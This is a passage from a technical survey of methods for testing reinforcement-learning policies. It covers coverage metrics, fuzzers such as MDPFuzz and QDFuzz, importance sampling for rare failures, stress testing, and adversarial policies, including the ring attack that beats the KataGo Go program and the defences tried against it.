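$$C=1-e^{-n/\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of abstract states the tester expects for that type of agent. If $\lambda=100$, finding 50 states gives a score of 39% and finding the expected 100 gives 63%, so the score is not the share of states covered. Setting $\lambda$ too low inflates the score.

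### Grouping states that look alike to the agent

A tester can also merge states according to how the agent values them. STARLA, a tool introduced in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022), divides the Q-value of each action $a$ in state $s$ by a bucket width $d$ and rounds up to get a bucket number, $\lceil Q(s,a)/d\rceil$. Two states belong to the same group if their bucket numbers match for every action.

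With $d=1$, a state where going left is worth 4.2 and going right is worth 7.8 is in the same group as a state where they are worth 4.6 and 7.1, but $d=0.5$ separates them. Buckets that are too narrow make the groups useless. At $d=0.005$, there were 195,073 groups, and a classifier that used them to predict failures was right 63% of the time, no better than labelling every episode a success.

STARLA uses the groups to construct episodes that are likely to fail. It cuts two recorded episodes where they pass through the same group, joins the start of one to the end of the other, and sometimes alters a state slightly. It favours episodes with a low return, a high predicted chance of failure, or little difference between the agent's two most likely actions. Low return alone would miss some failures, because a car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and score well. Finally, it runs the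 agent to find out which of the constructed episodes really occur.

In one task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart without running off the track. It ran off in 2,367 of STARLA's roughly 5,400 episodes and in 1,789 of the same number of random tests. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the figures were 466 and 390 out of about 2,900. These totals exclude the random episodes STARLA learned from. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included them, STARLA's lead on Mountain Car shrank from 19.5% to 11%.

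The balancing agent failed a third of the random tests, so its results are a poor guide to finding rare failures in a good policy. Some of the failures STARLA found also required the researchers to intervene. When the agent departed from the constructed episode, they replaced its observation with the recorded one, which was usually very similar.

A more basic weakness of this grouping as a measure of coverage is that it repeats the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly gives the same Q-values to a steady pose and one that is about to topple, a successful test from the steady pose will count as covering both. The Amidar agent's misjudged values show that this risk is real.

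### How MDPFuzz looks for new behaviour

Fuzzing is a long-established way of testing software, in which a program feeds the software large numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted it to policies. The input is a starting state, such as the positions of all the cars in a simulated town, and a crash is any outcome that the tester defines as a failure. The procedure has five steps:

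1. Draw a pool of random starting states, called seeds. Run the policy from each seed, then again after a tiny change to it. The seed's sensitivity is the difference in return divided by the size of the change.
2. Pick a seed, favouring sensitive ones, and alter it slightly.
3. Run the policy from the altered seed, and record a failure if it crashes.
4. If it doesn't crash, add the altered seed to the pool if its return was lower than the original's or if it led to a new enough sequence of states.
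5. Go back to step 2 until time runs out.

To decide whether a sequence is new, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs fill that part of the space. It does this with Gaussian mixtures, which approximate a complicated distribution by adding several bell curves together. The next state in a Markov decision process depends only on the current state and action, so the program can calculate the density of a sequence $s_1,\dots,s_M$ from single states and neighbouring pairs:

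$$p(s_1)\times\frac{p(s_1,s_2)}{p(s_1)}\times\frac{p(s_2,s_3)}{p(s_2)}\times\cdots\times\frac{p(s_{M-1},s_M)}{p(s_{M-1})}$$

One mixture estimates the density of single states, and another estimates the density of pairs of states. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the program adds the seed to the pool. It then updates the mixtures, which raises the density to 0.048, so similar sequences no longer count as new. On a driving task, the density calculation took 0.25 seconds, while comparing a sequence with 1,000 earlier ones individually took 54 seconds.

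A density can identify a novel test, but it doesn't show how much of the space remains untested. It also becomes erratic over long sequences because it multiplies many ratios. The product of 100 ratios is about 14,000 if each is 1.1 and about 0.00003 if each is 0.9. In practice, most densities were close to either zero or infinity.

### Whether novelty leads to failures

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five systems, including two self-driving policies and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and found nearly 600 crashes. They found fewer when they removed the density rule, so that the pool gained a seed only when the return fell. On the aircraft system, this version found almost no crashes after the first four hours, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight.

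Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. They found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, for instance, the pool stored the final state of each run instead of its starting state. They fixed the bugs and repeated the comparison on four tasks. The fuzzer without the coverage model found more failures on three of them, and the full version found more only on CARLA, a driving simulator.

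They then rewrote both versions from scratch and tested them on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per run. The version without the coverage model found at least as many failures as the full version on every task. It found 175% more on the aircraft system and 33% more on CARLA, and the differences on the other tasks were small. Both versions ran the same number of tests, so the time spent calculating densities can't explain the result, even though on every task except CARLA the full version spent longer on coverage than on running the policy. Trying 20 other settings of the coverage model didn't change the overall result.

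Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, so altering seeds with sensitive or falling returns seems to help. Novelty may add little because most new behaviour is harmless. If a car takes an unfamiliar but safe route, that test enters the pool just as it would if the car had nearly hit a wall. The replication tested only one coverage model, and the researchers acknowledge that others could do better.

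### Six methods on the same tasks

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares MDPFuzz with random testing and four newer methods. CureFuzz measures novelty by how badly one neural network predicts another's output. G-Model generates starting states with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if its states resemble those of earlier tests. QDFuzz keeps an archive of tests in which the policy behaved in different ways.

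Each method had 12 hours per task and five runs. In a preliminary check, the agents failed 1.1% of random tests on MountainCar, 1.6% on BipedalWalker and 7.2% on CARLA. The table shows the average number of distinct failures, with the number of tests and the failure rate.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 of 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 of 2,377 (6.61%) |
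| MDPFuzz | 5,861 of 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 of 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 of 1,909 (15.19%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 of 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 of 2,217 (6.33%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 of 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 of 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 of 2,380 (7.92%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 of 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 of 2,067 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 of 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 of 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 of 2,175 (9.02%) |

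MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task, but on MountainCar it found only about 2% more than random testing. Random testing also came second on BipedalWalker, ahead of four purpose-built methods. On CARLA, the number of failures MDPFuzz found varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 55% of the mean) that its lead over QDFuzz is uncertain.

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. Speed helps explain why MDPFuzz beat QDFuzz on BipedalWalker, where QDFuzz had the higher failure rate but MDPFuzz ran 2.7 times as many tests. Speed can't explain why MDPFuzz beat random testing, which ran more tests on all three tasks, so MDPFuzz's tests must have been better chosen.

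The comparison doesn't show that coverage guidance helps. Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication's findings, but they didn't run it with and without the coverage model. MDPFuzz could have chosen better tests entirely because it favours sensitive seeds and low returns. If speed also helps, that is another reason to leave out the coverage model's slow density calculation. SeqDivFuzz, which relies most on coverage, found the fewest failures on two of the three tasks.

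### Different failures or the same one again

A high failure count can be misleading because Kang and colleagues treat two failures as distinct if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. A thousand slightly different falls over the same step would count as a thousand failures. The researchers therefore also grouped similar failures into clusters, once by starting conditions and once by trajectory.

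SeqDivFuzz, which they single out as good at finding variety, found it mainly in starting conditions. When grouped by starting conditions, its failures on BipedalWalker formed an average of 8.0 clusters, compared with 2.0 for every other method. When grouped by trajectory, they formed only 2.0, compared with 16.4 for QDFuzz, 15.8 for random testing and 13.0 for MDPFuzz. SeqDivFuzz had found many kinds of terrain on which the robot fell in much the same way. It had also found only 97 failures, which leaves less room for variety. On CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most failures, but they formed only 2.0 clusters by trajectory. Two is probably the lowest number the clustering method can return, so an average of 2.0 may mean no detectable variety.

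In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues introduce QDFuzz and argue that testers should look for different failures instead of as many as possible. QDFuzz uses quality-diversity search, which looks for the best example of each kind of behaviour. For a simulated lunar lander, they described each run by where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling, and divided the possible combinations into a grid of 50 by 50 bins. An algorithm called MAP-Elites keeps the test with the lowest return in each bin, alters some of these tests, and sorts the new tests into bins by the same rule. It always keeps a test that fills an empty bin, so the search doesn't settle on one kind of bad landing.

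With 5,000 tests per run, MAP-Elites found up to about three times as many failures on the lunar lander as random testing did, in nearly three times as many bins. It found 30% more failures than random testing on BipedalWalker, with no clear increase in the variety of failing behaviour, and 12% more on a simple taxi game. An algorithm that ignored returns and searched only for novelty beat MAP-Elites on BipedalWalker but found 23% fewer failures than random testing on the taxi game.

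The measured variety depends on which behaviour the tester records. On Lunar Lander, the states at the moment of failure were up to 30% less spread out for MAP-Elites than for random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander touched down in many different ways and then slid into the same piece of terrain. On BipedalWalker, replacing the two recorded features with other sensible ones reduced MAP-Elites' advantage over random testing from 30% to as little as 11.5%.

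Varied failures might be more useful for repairing a policy. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on failures from each method, then ran all six methods again. When the agent was retrained on SeqDivFuzz's failures, every method found 2% to 80% fewer failures than before. When it was retrained on QDFuzz's failures, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer but MDPFuzz found 31% more. Retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures did not measurably improve ordinary performance, however. The agent still failed 1.6% of the time on 1,000 separate random tests, the same rate as before.

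### Failures that no policy could avoid

A search for failures can easily produce tests that start in states where failure is unavoidable. Pang and colleagues tried to prevent this when designing each task. In CARLA, for example, the tested car starts at rest and the other cars won't cause a crash, so braking is always safe. Such rules are hard to write for every simulator. In Kang and colleagues' version of CARLA, a starting configuration has 66 numbers, and nobody can check by hand which combinations are feasible.

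Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start, which shows that the start is controllable. The second policies failed none of the random tests on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and 2.5% of those on CARLA.

This check favors the tested policy because it discards states where both policies fail, even though a third policy might succeed there. Policies trained in similar ways are likely to share weaknesses, so the counts in the table are probably too low.

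Chance can push the count the other way. CARLA picks other cars' turns at junctions at random, and testers can't fully control this, according to the replication study of MDPFuzz. Suppose both policies succeed half the time from a given start. If each is run once, there is a 25% chance that the tested policy will fail and the second will succeed, and the check will then count bad luck as a fault in the tested policy. Running both policies several times from each start would mostly solve this.

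### Spreading tests evenly

Testing methods guided by the return have a further problem when a policy is very good. In the pole-balancing task, every successful run lasts the full 500 steps and earns 500 points, so the return doesn't show which successes were close to failure. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) proposes a method called PRT that ignores returns. PRT places each new test in a large gap between earlier ones, working through one dimension at a time. It also prioritizes the settings that a person would expect to be hardest, which for pole balancing are the most extreme starting positions and speeds.

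Lin and colleagues tested agents that had failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. They counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure and averaged the counts over 20 attempts.

| Method | Pole balancing | Lunar lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
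| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in the comparison by Kang and colleagues, but it needed almost five times as many tests as random testing to find its first failure on pole balancing. Once a fuzzer finds one failure, it can find many more by altering nearby seeds, which raises the total but doesn't help it find the first. For a policy that rarely fails, the number of tests needed to find the first failure may matter more than the total number of failures found.

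On Mountain Car, low returns surround the region where the agent fails, and MDPFuzz found that region after 96 tests, apparently not counting the 2,000 successful runs it started with. Its tests there were less evenly spread than random ones, so high test coverage isn't always the quickest way to find a failure. On Humanoid, the coverage model's density calculation took about 553 seconds per test. Preparing the 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues switched the model off.

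PRT's tests were the most evenly spread on every task, but its success isn't clear evidence for coverage either, because Lin and colleagues didn't test even spacing separately from the priority given to hard settings. On three of the tasks, they mapped failures for agents trained with several algorithms, and many of the failures clustered near the settings they had marked as hard. Some of PRT's advantage must come from this human knowledge of which settings are hard.

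Other failures were isolated points far from the hard settings, and only evenly spaced tests help find them. This can work in two dimensions, but a starting pose for the Humanoid robot has 47 numbers. Trying every combination of just two values for each number would take about 140 trillion tests.

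## Searching for the worst rollouts

Testers can't space tests evenly through a space with dozens of dimensions, so they usually draw starting states at random. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each episode, $n$ independent episodes will all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. That probability drops to 5% when $pn$ reaches about 3. After $n$ episodes without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that

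$$p<\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{(approximately)}$$

A thousand clean episodes leave room for a failure rate of 0.3%, or one failure in about 330 episodes.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median agent of the five they tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes would show no falls 99% of the time. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent used in training.

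### Whether, how often and how badly

A tester may want to know whether a policy can fail at all, how often it fails, or how bad its worst failure is. Policies can rank differently on these questions. A car that scrapes a kerb once in 100 trips fails more often than one that hits a pedestrian once in a million trips, but its failures are much less serious.

A single failed rollout proves that a policy can fail. No finite number of successful rollouts can rule out failure, but formal verification sometimes can. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that either prove a policy safe or return a counterexample. Many of these need a mathematical model of the environment or access to the network's weights, and some scale badly.

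To find out how often a policy fails, a tester needs an estimate weighted by how common each situation is. A pile of failures from a search won't do, because the search looked for them. Severity is harder still. The worst rollout found shows that things can get at least that bad, but a longer search might find something worse. (CVaR doesn't settle this, because it is an average.)

### Learning from weaker agents

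Uesato and colleagues wanted to find failures without running the agent hundreds of thousands of times. They trained a neural network to predict the probability $f(x)$ that the agent would fail from a starting state $x$. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply enough examples, but earlier versions had failed much more often. The method has four steps:

1. During the agent's training, record the starting state of each episode, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration the agent was using, and whether it failed.
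2. Train the predictor on these records, leaving out the earliest part of training, when the agent failed constantly.
3. Draw a large batch of random starting states, and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
4. If the agent succeeds, draw a new batch and try again.

The batches contained 10,000 starting states for the humanoid and 1,000 for a simulated car, which had to drive around randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall. Making a prediction takes far less computation than running an episode. The predictions also don't have to match the finished agent's actual failure rate. If they are all 100 times too high, the same starting state still ranks highest.

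The humanoid's starting poses came from successful runs by a separately trained agent, so they were controllable states. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Retrying starts that caused failures in training | not useful | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
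| Search guided by the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

Random testing would take about 77 hours to find a fall for the median humanoid, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor beforehand.

Retrying old failures is simple and sometimes works well, but it can miss failures that remain. One humanoid no longer fell from any of the poses that had toppled it in training, but it still fell from others. *DreamTest* (2026), which also uses a learned model to choose tests, identifies two related mistakes in how researchers evaluate such searches. They may count failures from training that the agent has since learned to avoid, and they may count known failures that the search has merely found again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns every case with the final agent and counts only new failures.

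### Estimating the failure rate

The guided search took 33 episodes to find a fall, but that number doesn't measure how often the humanoid falls. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and gives each result less weight to compensate.

Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability of starting state $x$ in ordinary use, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that the tester chooses it. $C_i$ is 1 if the agent fails in test $i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

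$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mu(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

To see why this is unbiased, let $f_*(x)$ be the true probability of failure from $x$. The expected contribution of one test is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{\mu(x)}{q(x)}\,f_*(x)=\sum_x\mu(x)\,f_*(x)=p$$

The tester's choice of $q$ cancels out, leaving the failure rate in ordinary use, as long as $q$ gives a nonzero probability to every starting state from which the agent could fail. A bad predictor therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make the estimate very erratic.

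Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when

$$q(x)\propto\mu(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$$

and they used the predictor $f$ in place of the unknown $f_*$. The square root appears because chance also affects the result from a given start. When failures are rare, the standard deviation of a single outcome is about $\sqrt{f_*(x)}$, so this rule puts more tests where the results are more uncertain. To carry it out, the program draws a start at random, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and runs the agent only from the starts it keeps.

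Suppose 1% of starts are slippery and the agent fails from them once in 100 attempts. The other 99% are dry, and the agent fails from those once in a million. The true failure rate is

$$0.01\times0.01+0.99\times0.000001\approx0.0001$$

so 10,000 ordinary tests would produce about one failure. Multiplying each frequency by the square root of the failure probability gives $0.01\times0.1=0.001$ for slippery starts and $0.99\times0.001=0.00099$ for dry ones, so each kind gets about half of the tests. About 5,000 tests on slippery starts would produce 50 failures. Slippery starts are now 50 times as common as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as $1/50$, and the estimate is $50\times0.02/10{,}000=0.0001$, as it should be. It now rests on about 50 failures instead of one.

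In the experiments, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. For the car, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose between 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different points in its training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing. Taking the last version would also have been a poor choice, because the failure rate went up and down during training.

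### When weaker agents fail differently

The predictor is useful only if earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures, a limitation that Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. A humanoid might learn to cope with every pose that used to topple it but begin tripping over its own feet. The guided search could then do worse than random testing, because it would almost never try starting states that the predictor rated as safe.

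The estimate of the failure rate could also be misleading. In the example above, suppose another 1% of starts are icy and just as dangerous as the slippery ones, but the predictor rates them as safe as the dry ones. The true failure rate would then be about 0.0002. Only about 50 of the 10,000 tests would begin on ice, and about 60% of the time none of those would fail, leaving the estimate at about 0.0001, half the true rate. If one did fail, it would count 100 times as much as a failure on a slippery start, and the estimate would jump to 0.0003 or more. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions, but a tester who ran the evaluation once would probably get too low a figure.

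Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random tests' results if they include several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. It protects against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common, but not when random testing has little chance of finding any.

Another option is to correct the predictor as testing proceeds. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a predictor on a substitute agent, then uses each test result from the real agent to update the predictor and choose the next test. This should help once the tests have found an unfamiliar kind of failure, but the first example still has to be found some other way.

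### Choosing what goes wrong

Uesato and colleagues searched only for dangerous starting states. Adaptive stress testing also controls what happens during an episode, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. It trains a second agent to make the tested system fail, and rewards that agent as follows:

- **At each ordinary step:** the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
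- **At the end, if the system failed:** a bonus.
- **At the end, if it didn't:** a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the system came to failing.

The miss distance lets the search make progress before it has found any failures. The logarithms make the search favour likely failures, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose a boat would capsize after three gusts that each have a probability of 0.1, or after one wave with a probability of 0.0001. The gusts have a joint probability of 0.001 and a total logarithm of −6.9, compared with −9.2 for the wave, so the agent gets a higher reward for using the gusts.

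Engineers first used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a ship's collision-avoidance system, with an agent that steers several other ships into that ship's path. The simulator combines components whose inner workings may be hidden, so the agent sees only part of what is happening. The researchers therefore gave it a memory of earlier observations.

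In some earlier ship tests, the agent controlled another vessel's acceleration directly, which could produce jerky pursuits that no real crew would attempt. Sitorus and colleagues instead let the agent choose waypoints that each had to bring the vessel closer to its destination. An earlier version of this approach, with only one hostile ship, had produced near-collisions but no collisions. The new agent learned to create dangerous encounters in various traffic situations, and the researchers could also make it effective against a different version of the collision-avoidance system.

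The most likely failure can be a small part of the total risk. If the most likely collision has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a thousand other possible collisions are each a tenth as likely, the total risk is about 1 in 100. An engineer who fixed only the most likely one would remove about 1% of the risk.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting methods estimate the total probability of failure by dividing the path to it into stages. Suppose a robot comes within a metre of a person in one run out of ten, within half a metre in a tenth of those runs, and so on through five stages that end in contact. The probability of contact is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. In general, if $F_1,\dots,F_L$ are increasingly dangerous events and $F_L$ is the failure itself,

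$$P(F_L)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L\mid F_{L-1})$$

A common version, subset simulation, runs a batch of tests and keeps the 10% that came closest to failure. It makes small random changes to those tests, keeps the new ones that come at least as close, and repeats this until it reaches actual failures. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. Random testing needs about 10 million samples to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%, while subset simulation needs about 100,000.

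The method depends on a score that rises as failure approaches. *SCARCE* learns one by comparing examples of failure with normal cases. Its estimate of how often an image classifier misreads handwritten digits had an error 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation with a conventional score. But learning the score requires examples of failure, which a tester of a very reliable policy lacks.

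Some failures also come with little warning. Rahn and colleagues' simulated walkers made sudden missteps that a score based on reward would have missed until it was too late. Uesato and colleagues had a similar problem. Their experiments recorded only whether the agent failed, so they didn't compare their method with subset simulation.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, reports that practitioners already use techniques like subset simulation. The practitioners named the large number of dimensions in traffic scenarios as a key limitation.

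### Opponents that win by falling over

In a game, a tester can look for a policy's failures by training an opponent against it. If the tested policy, usually called the victim, stays fixed, then it is part of the opponent's environment, and training the opponent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) did this with simulated robots that played simple sports. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which agents improve by playing copies or earlier versions of each other. The new opponents trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. They could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its network.

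In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost control even though nothing was stopping it from running past.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The runner then beat the adversary 99% of the time, so seeing the adversary's body must have caused the failure. Hiding the opponent is a poor remedy, though, because the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78% when the runner couldn't see it.

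Unfamiliar behaviour alone didn't confuse the runner. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. Random tests with strange opponents would therefore have made the runner look robust.

The attack's success varied with the game and the victim's body. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the match, the adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims. Four-legged victims were much harder to exploit than humanoids, perhaps because an opponent with fewer joints has fewer ways to look confusing.

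Further training against a particular adversary protected the runner from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically getting in its way.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated athletes weren't especially good at their sports, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tried the same approach on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo also learns by self-play, and before each move it searches through possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches.

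Their first adversary beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo didn't search, by tricking it into ending the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. A simple rule against passing too early stopped this completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the protected program. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

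| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

These results are for KataGo without the passing rule, and the last two come from only 50 games each. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end home computers.

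Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it isn't a better Go player than KataGo. It wins because KataGo misjudges the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture. The Amidar agent was similarly overconfident.

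One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several programs.

### Attempts at a defence

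In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed a small share of its training games to start from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was the developer's continued training of KataGo on example positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the vulnerability came from KataGo's type of network. The researchers trained adversaries against each of the defended programs.

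| Defended program | Search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on example positions, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| The same approach, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
| The same program and adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
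| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All of these adversaries used variations on the ring. The differences are subtle to a person and don't make the attack much harder to defend against. But the programs had evidently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger. The researchers also found a new kind of attack on the December 2023 program, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

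The defences did help. The separately trained adversary almost never won at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97.3% of games. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so a faster search could make this kind of defence more practical. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible method, MADRID, which searches for game situations where a policy plays badly and doesn't require training an opponent.

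In August 2026, the KataGo project began using transformer networks in its main training run, which it reports are stronger and more efficient than its earlier models. The win rates in the table don't apply to these networks. The losses of Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer suggest that switching to a transformer won't remove the weakness by itself, but the new networks have had much more training than that one.

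### Why the average record missed it

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited these weaknesses. Millions of games had shown accurately how KataGo performed against opponents who tried to play good Go, but they provided little evidence about how it would perform against an opponent who played badly in one particular way.

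An average weights each kind of opponent by how often it appeared in the test. If one opponent in 10,000 had used the ring strategy and won 97% of the time, KataGo's overall win rate would have fallen by only about 0.01 percentage points. But opponents can choose their strategy, and once they know about the ring, they can all use it. KataGo's win rate against them could then fall to 3%. A strong average record is therefore good evidence about performance under similar conditions, but weak evidence when someone can choose the conditions.

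Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play helps cause these blind spots, even though each player is always trying to beat the other. A program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot has no incentive to attack it, so neither side learns to defend it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Training can make other agents harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports on Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained to beat Solly earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. Both figures are lower bounds on how much an opponent could win, because a better attacker might find weaknesses these opponents missed.

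### Whether the worst case could happen

The main objection to worst-case testing is that any policy will fail if the tester has enough control over the environment. A humanoid that falls when someone drops a very heavy object on it doesn't need redesigning. If developers train against every failure a search finds, they may make the policy worse at its job to protect it from events that will never happen.

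Some searches do put the policy in situations it couldn't otherwise face. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of a player's legal actions in a simplified form of poker. The player's average result fell from −0.13 to −0.89 when actions were removed at random, and to −1.89 when the adversary chose them. Deliberate search again did much more damage than chance, but a real poker opponent can't take away the option to fold. The result would matter more for a robot whose joints might jam.

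The other adversaries had no such powers. The Go adversary made only legal moves, the fallen blocker controlled only its own body, and Uesato and colleagues tested the humanoid only from poses that could come up in ordinary testing. These failures were all possible, but not necessarily likely.

Likelihood weighting addresses much of the objection. Importance sampling finds the humanoid's falls quickly but still estimates that they happen about once in 110,000 episodes. Adaptive stress testing penalises improbable disturbances, so it favours more probable ones that still cause a failure. A developer can then weigh the probability of a failure against the harm it does. At the estimated rate, falls reduce the total benefit by less than 1% if each one offsets the benefit of 1,000 successful episodes, but the robot does more harm than good if each offsets the benefit of a million.

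When a failure is that serious, even a tiny probability matters. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the $3/n$ rule, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that its cars were worth deploying.

The weights are accurate only if the model used to compute them is accurate. If fog is ten times as common on real roads as in the simulator, a failure that happens only in fog will get a tenth of the weight it should. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises evaluations that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. The $3/n$ bound has the same problem because it holds only for conditions like those in the test.

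Likelihood weighting works least well when the danger comes from an opponent. A model based on human games played before 2022 would have given the ring strategy a probability close to zero, and a tester might reasonably have dismissed it as unrealistic. The strategy became more likely because Wang and colleagues published it and it worked. When a policy faces people who gain from its failure, how hard an attack is to find is a better guide to the risk than how often it has appeared. Tseng and colleagues therefore also judge a defence by how much computing power it takes to train an adversary that beats it. By that measure, KataGo was still fairly easy to beat at 512 visits after the nine rounds of training, since the successful adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

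## Comparing policies by their trajectories and by behavioural fingerprints

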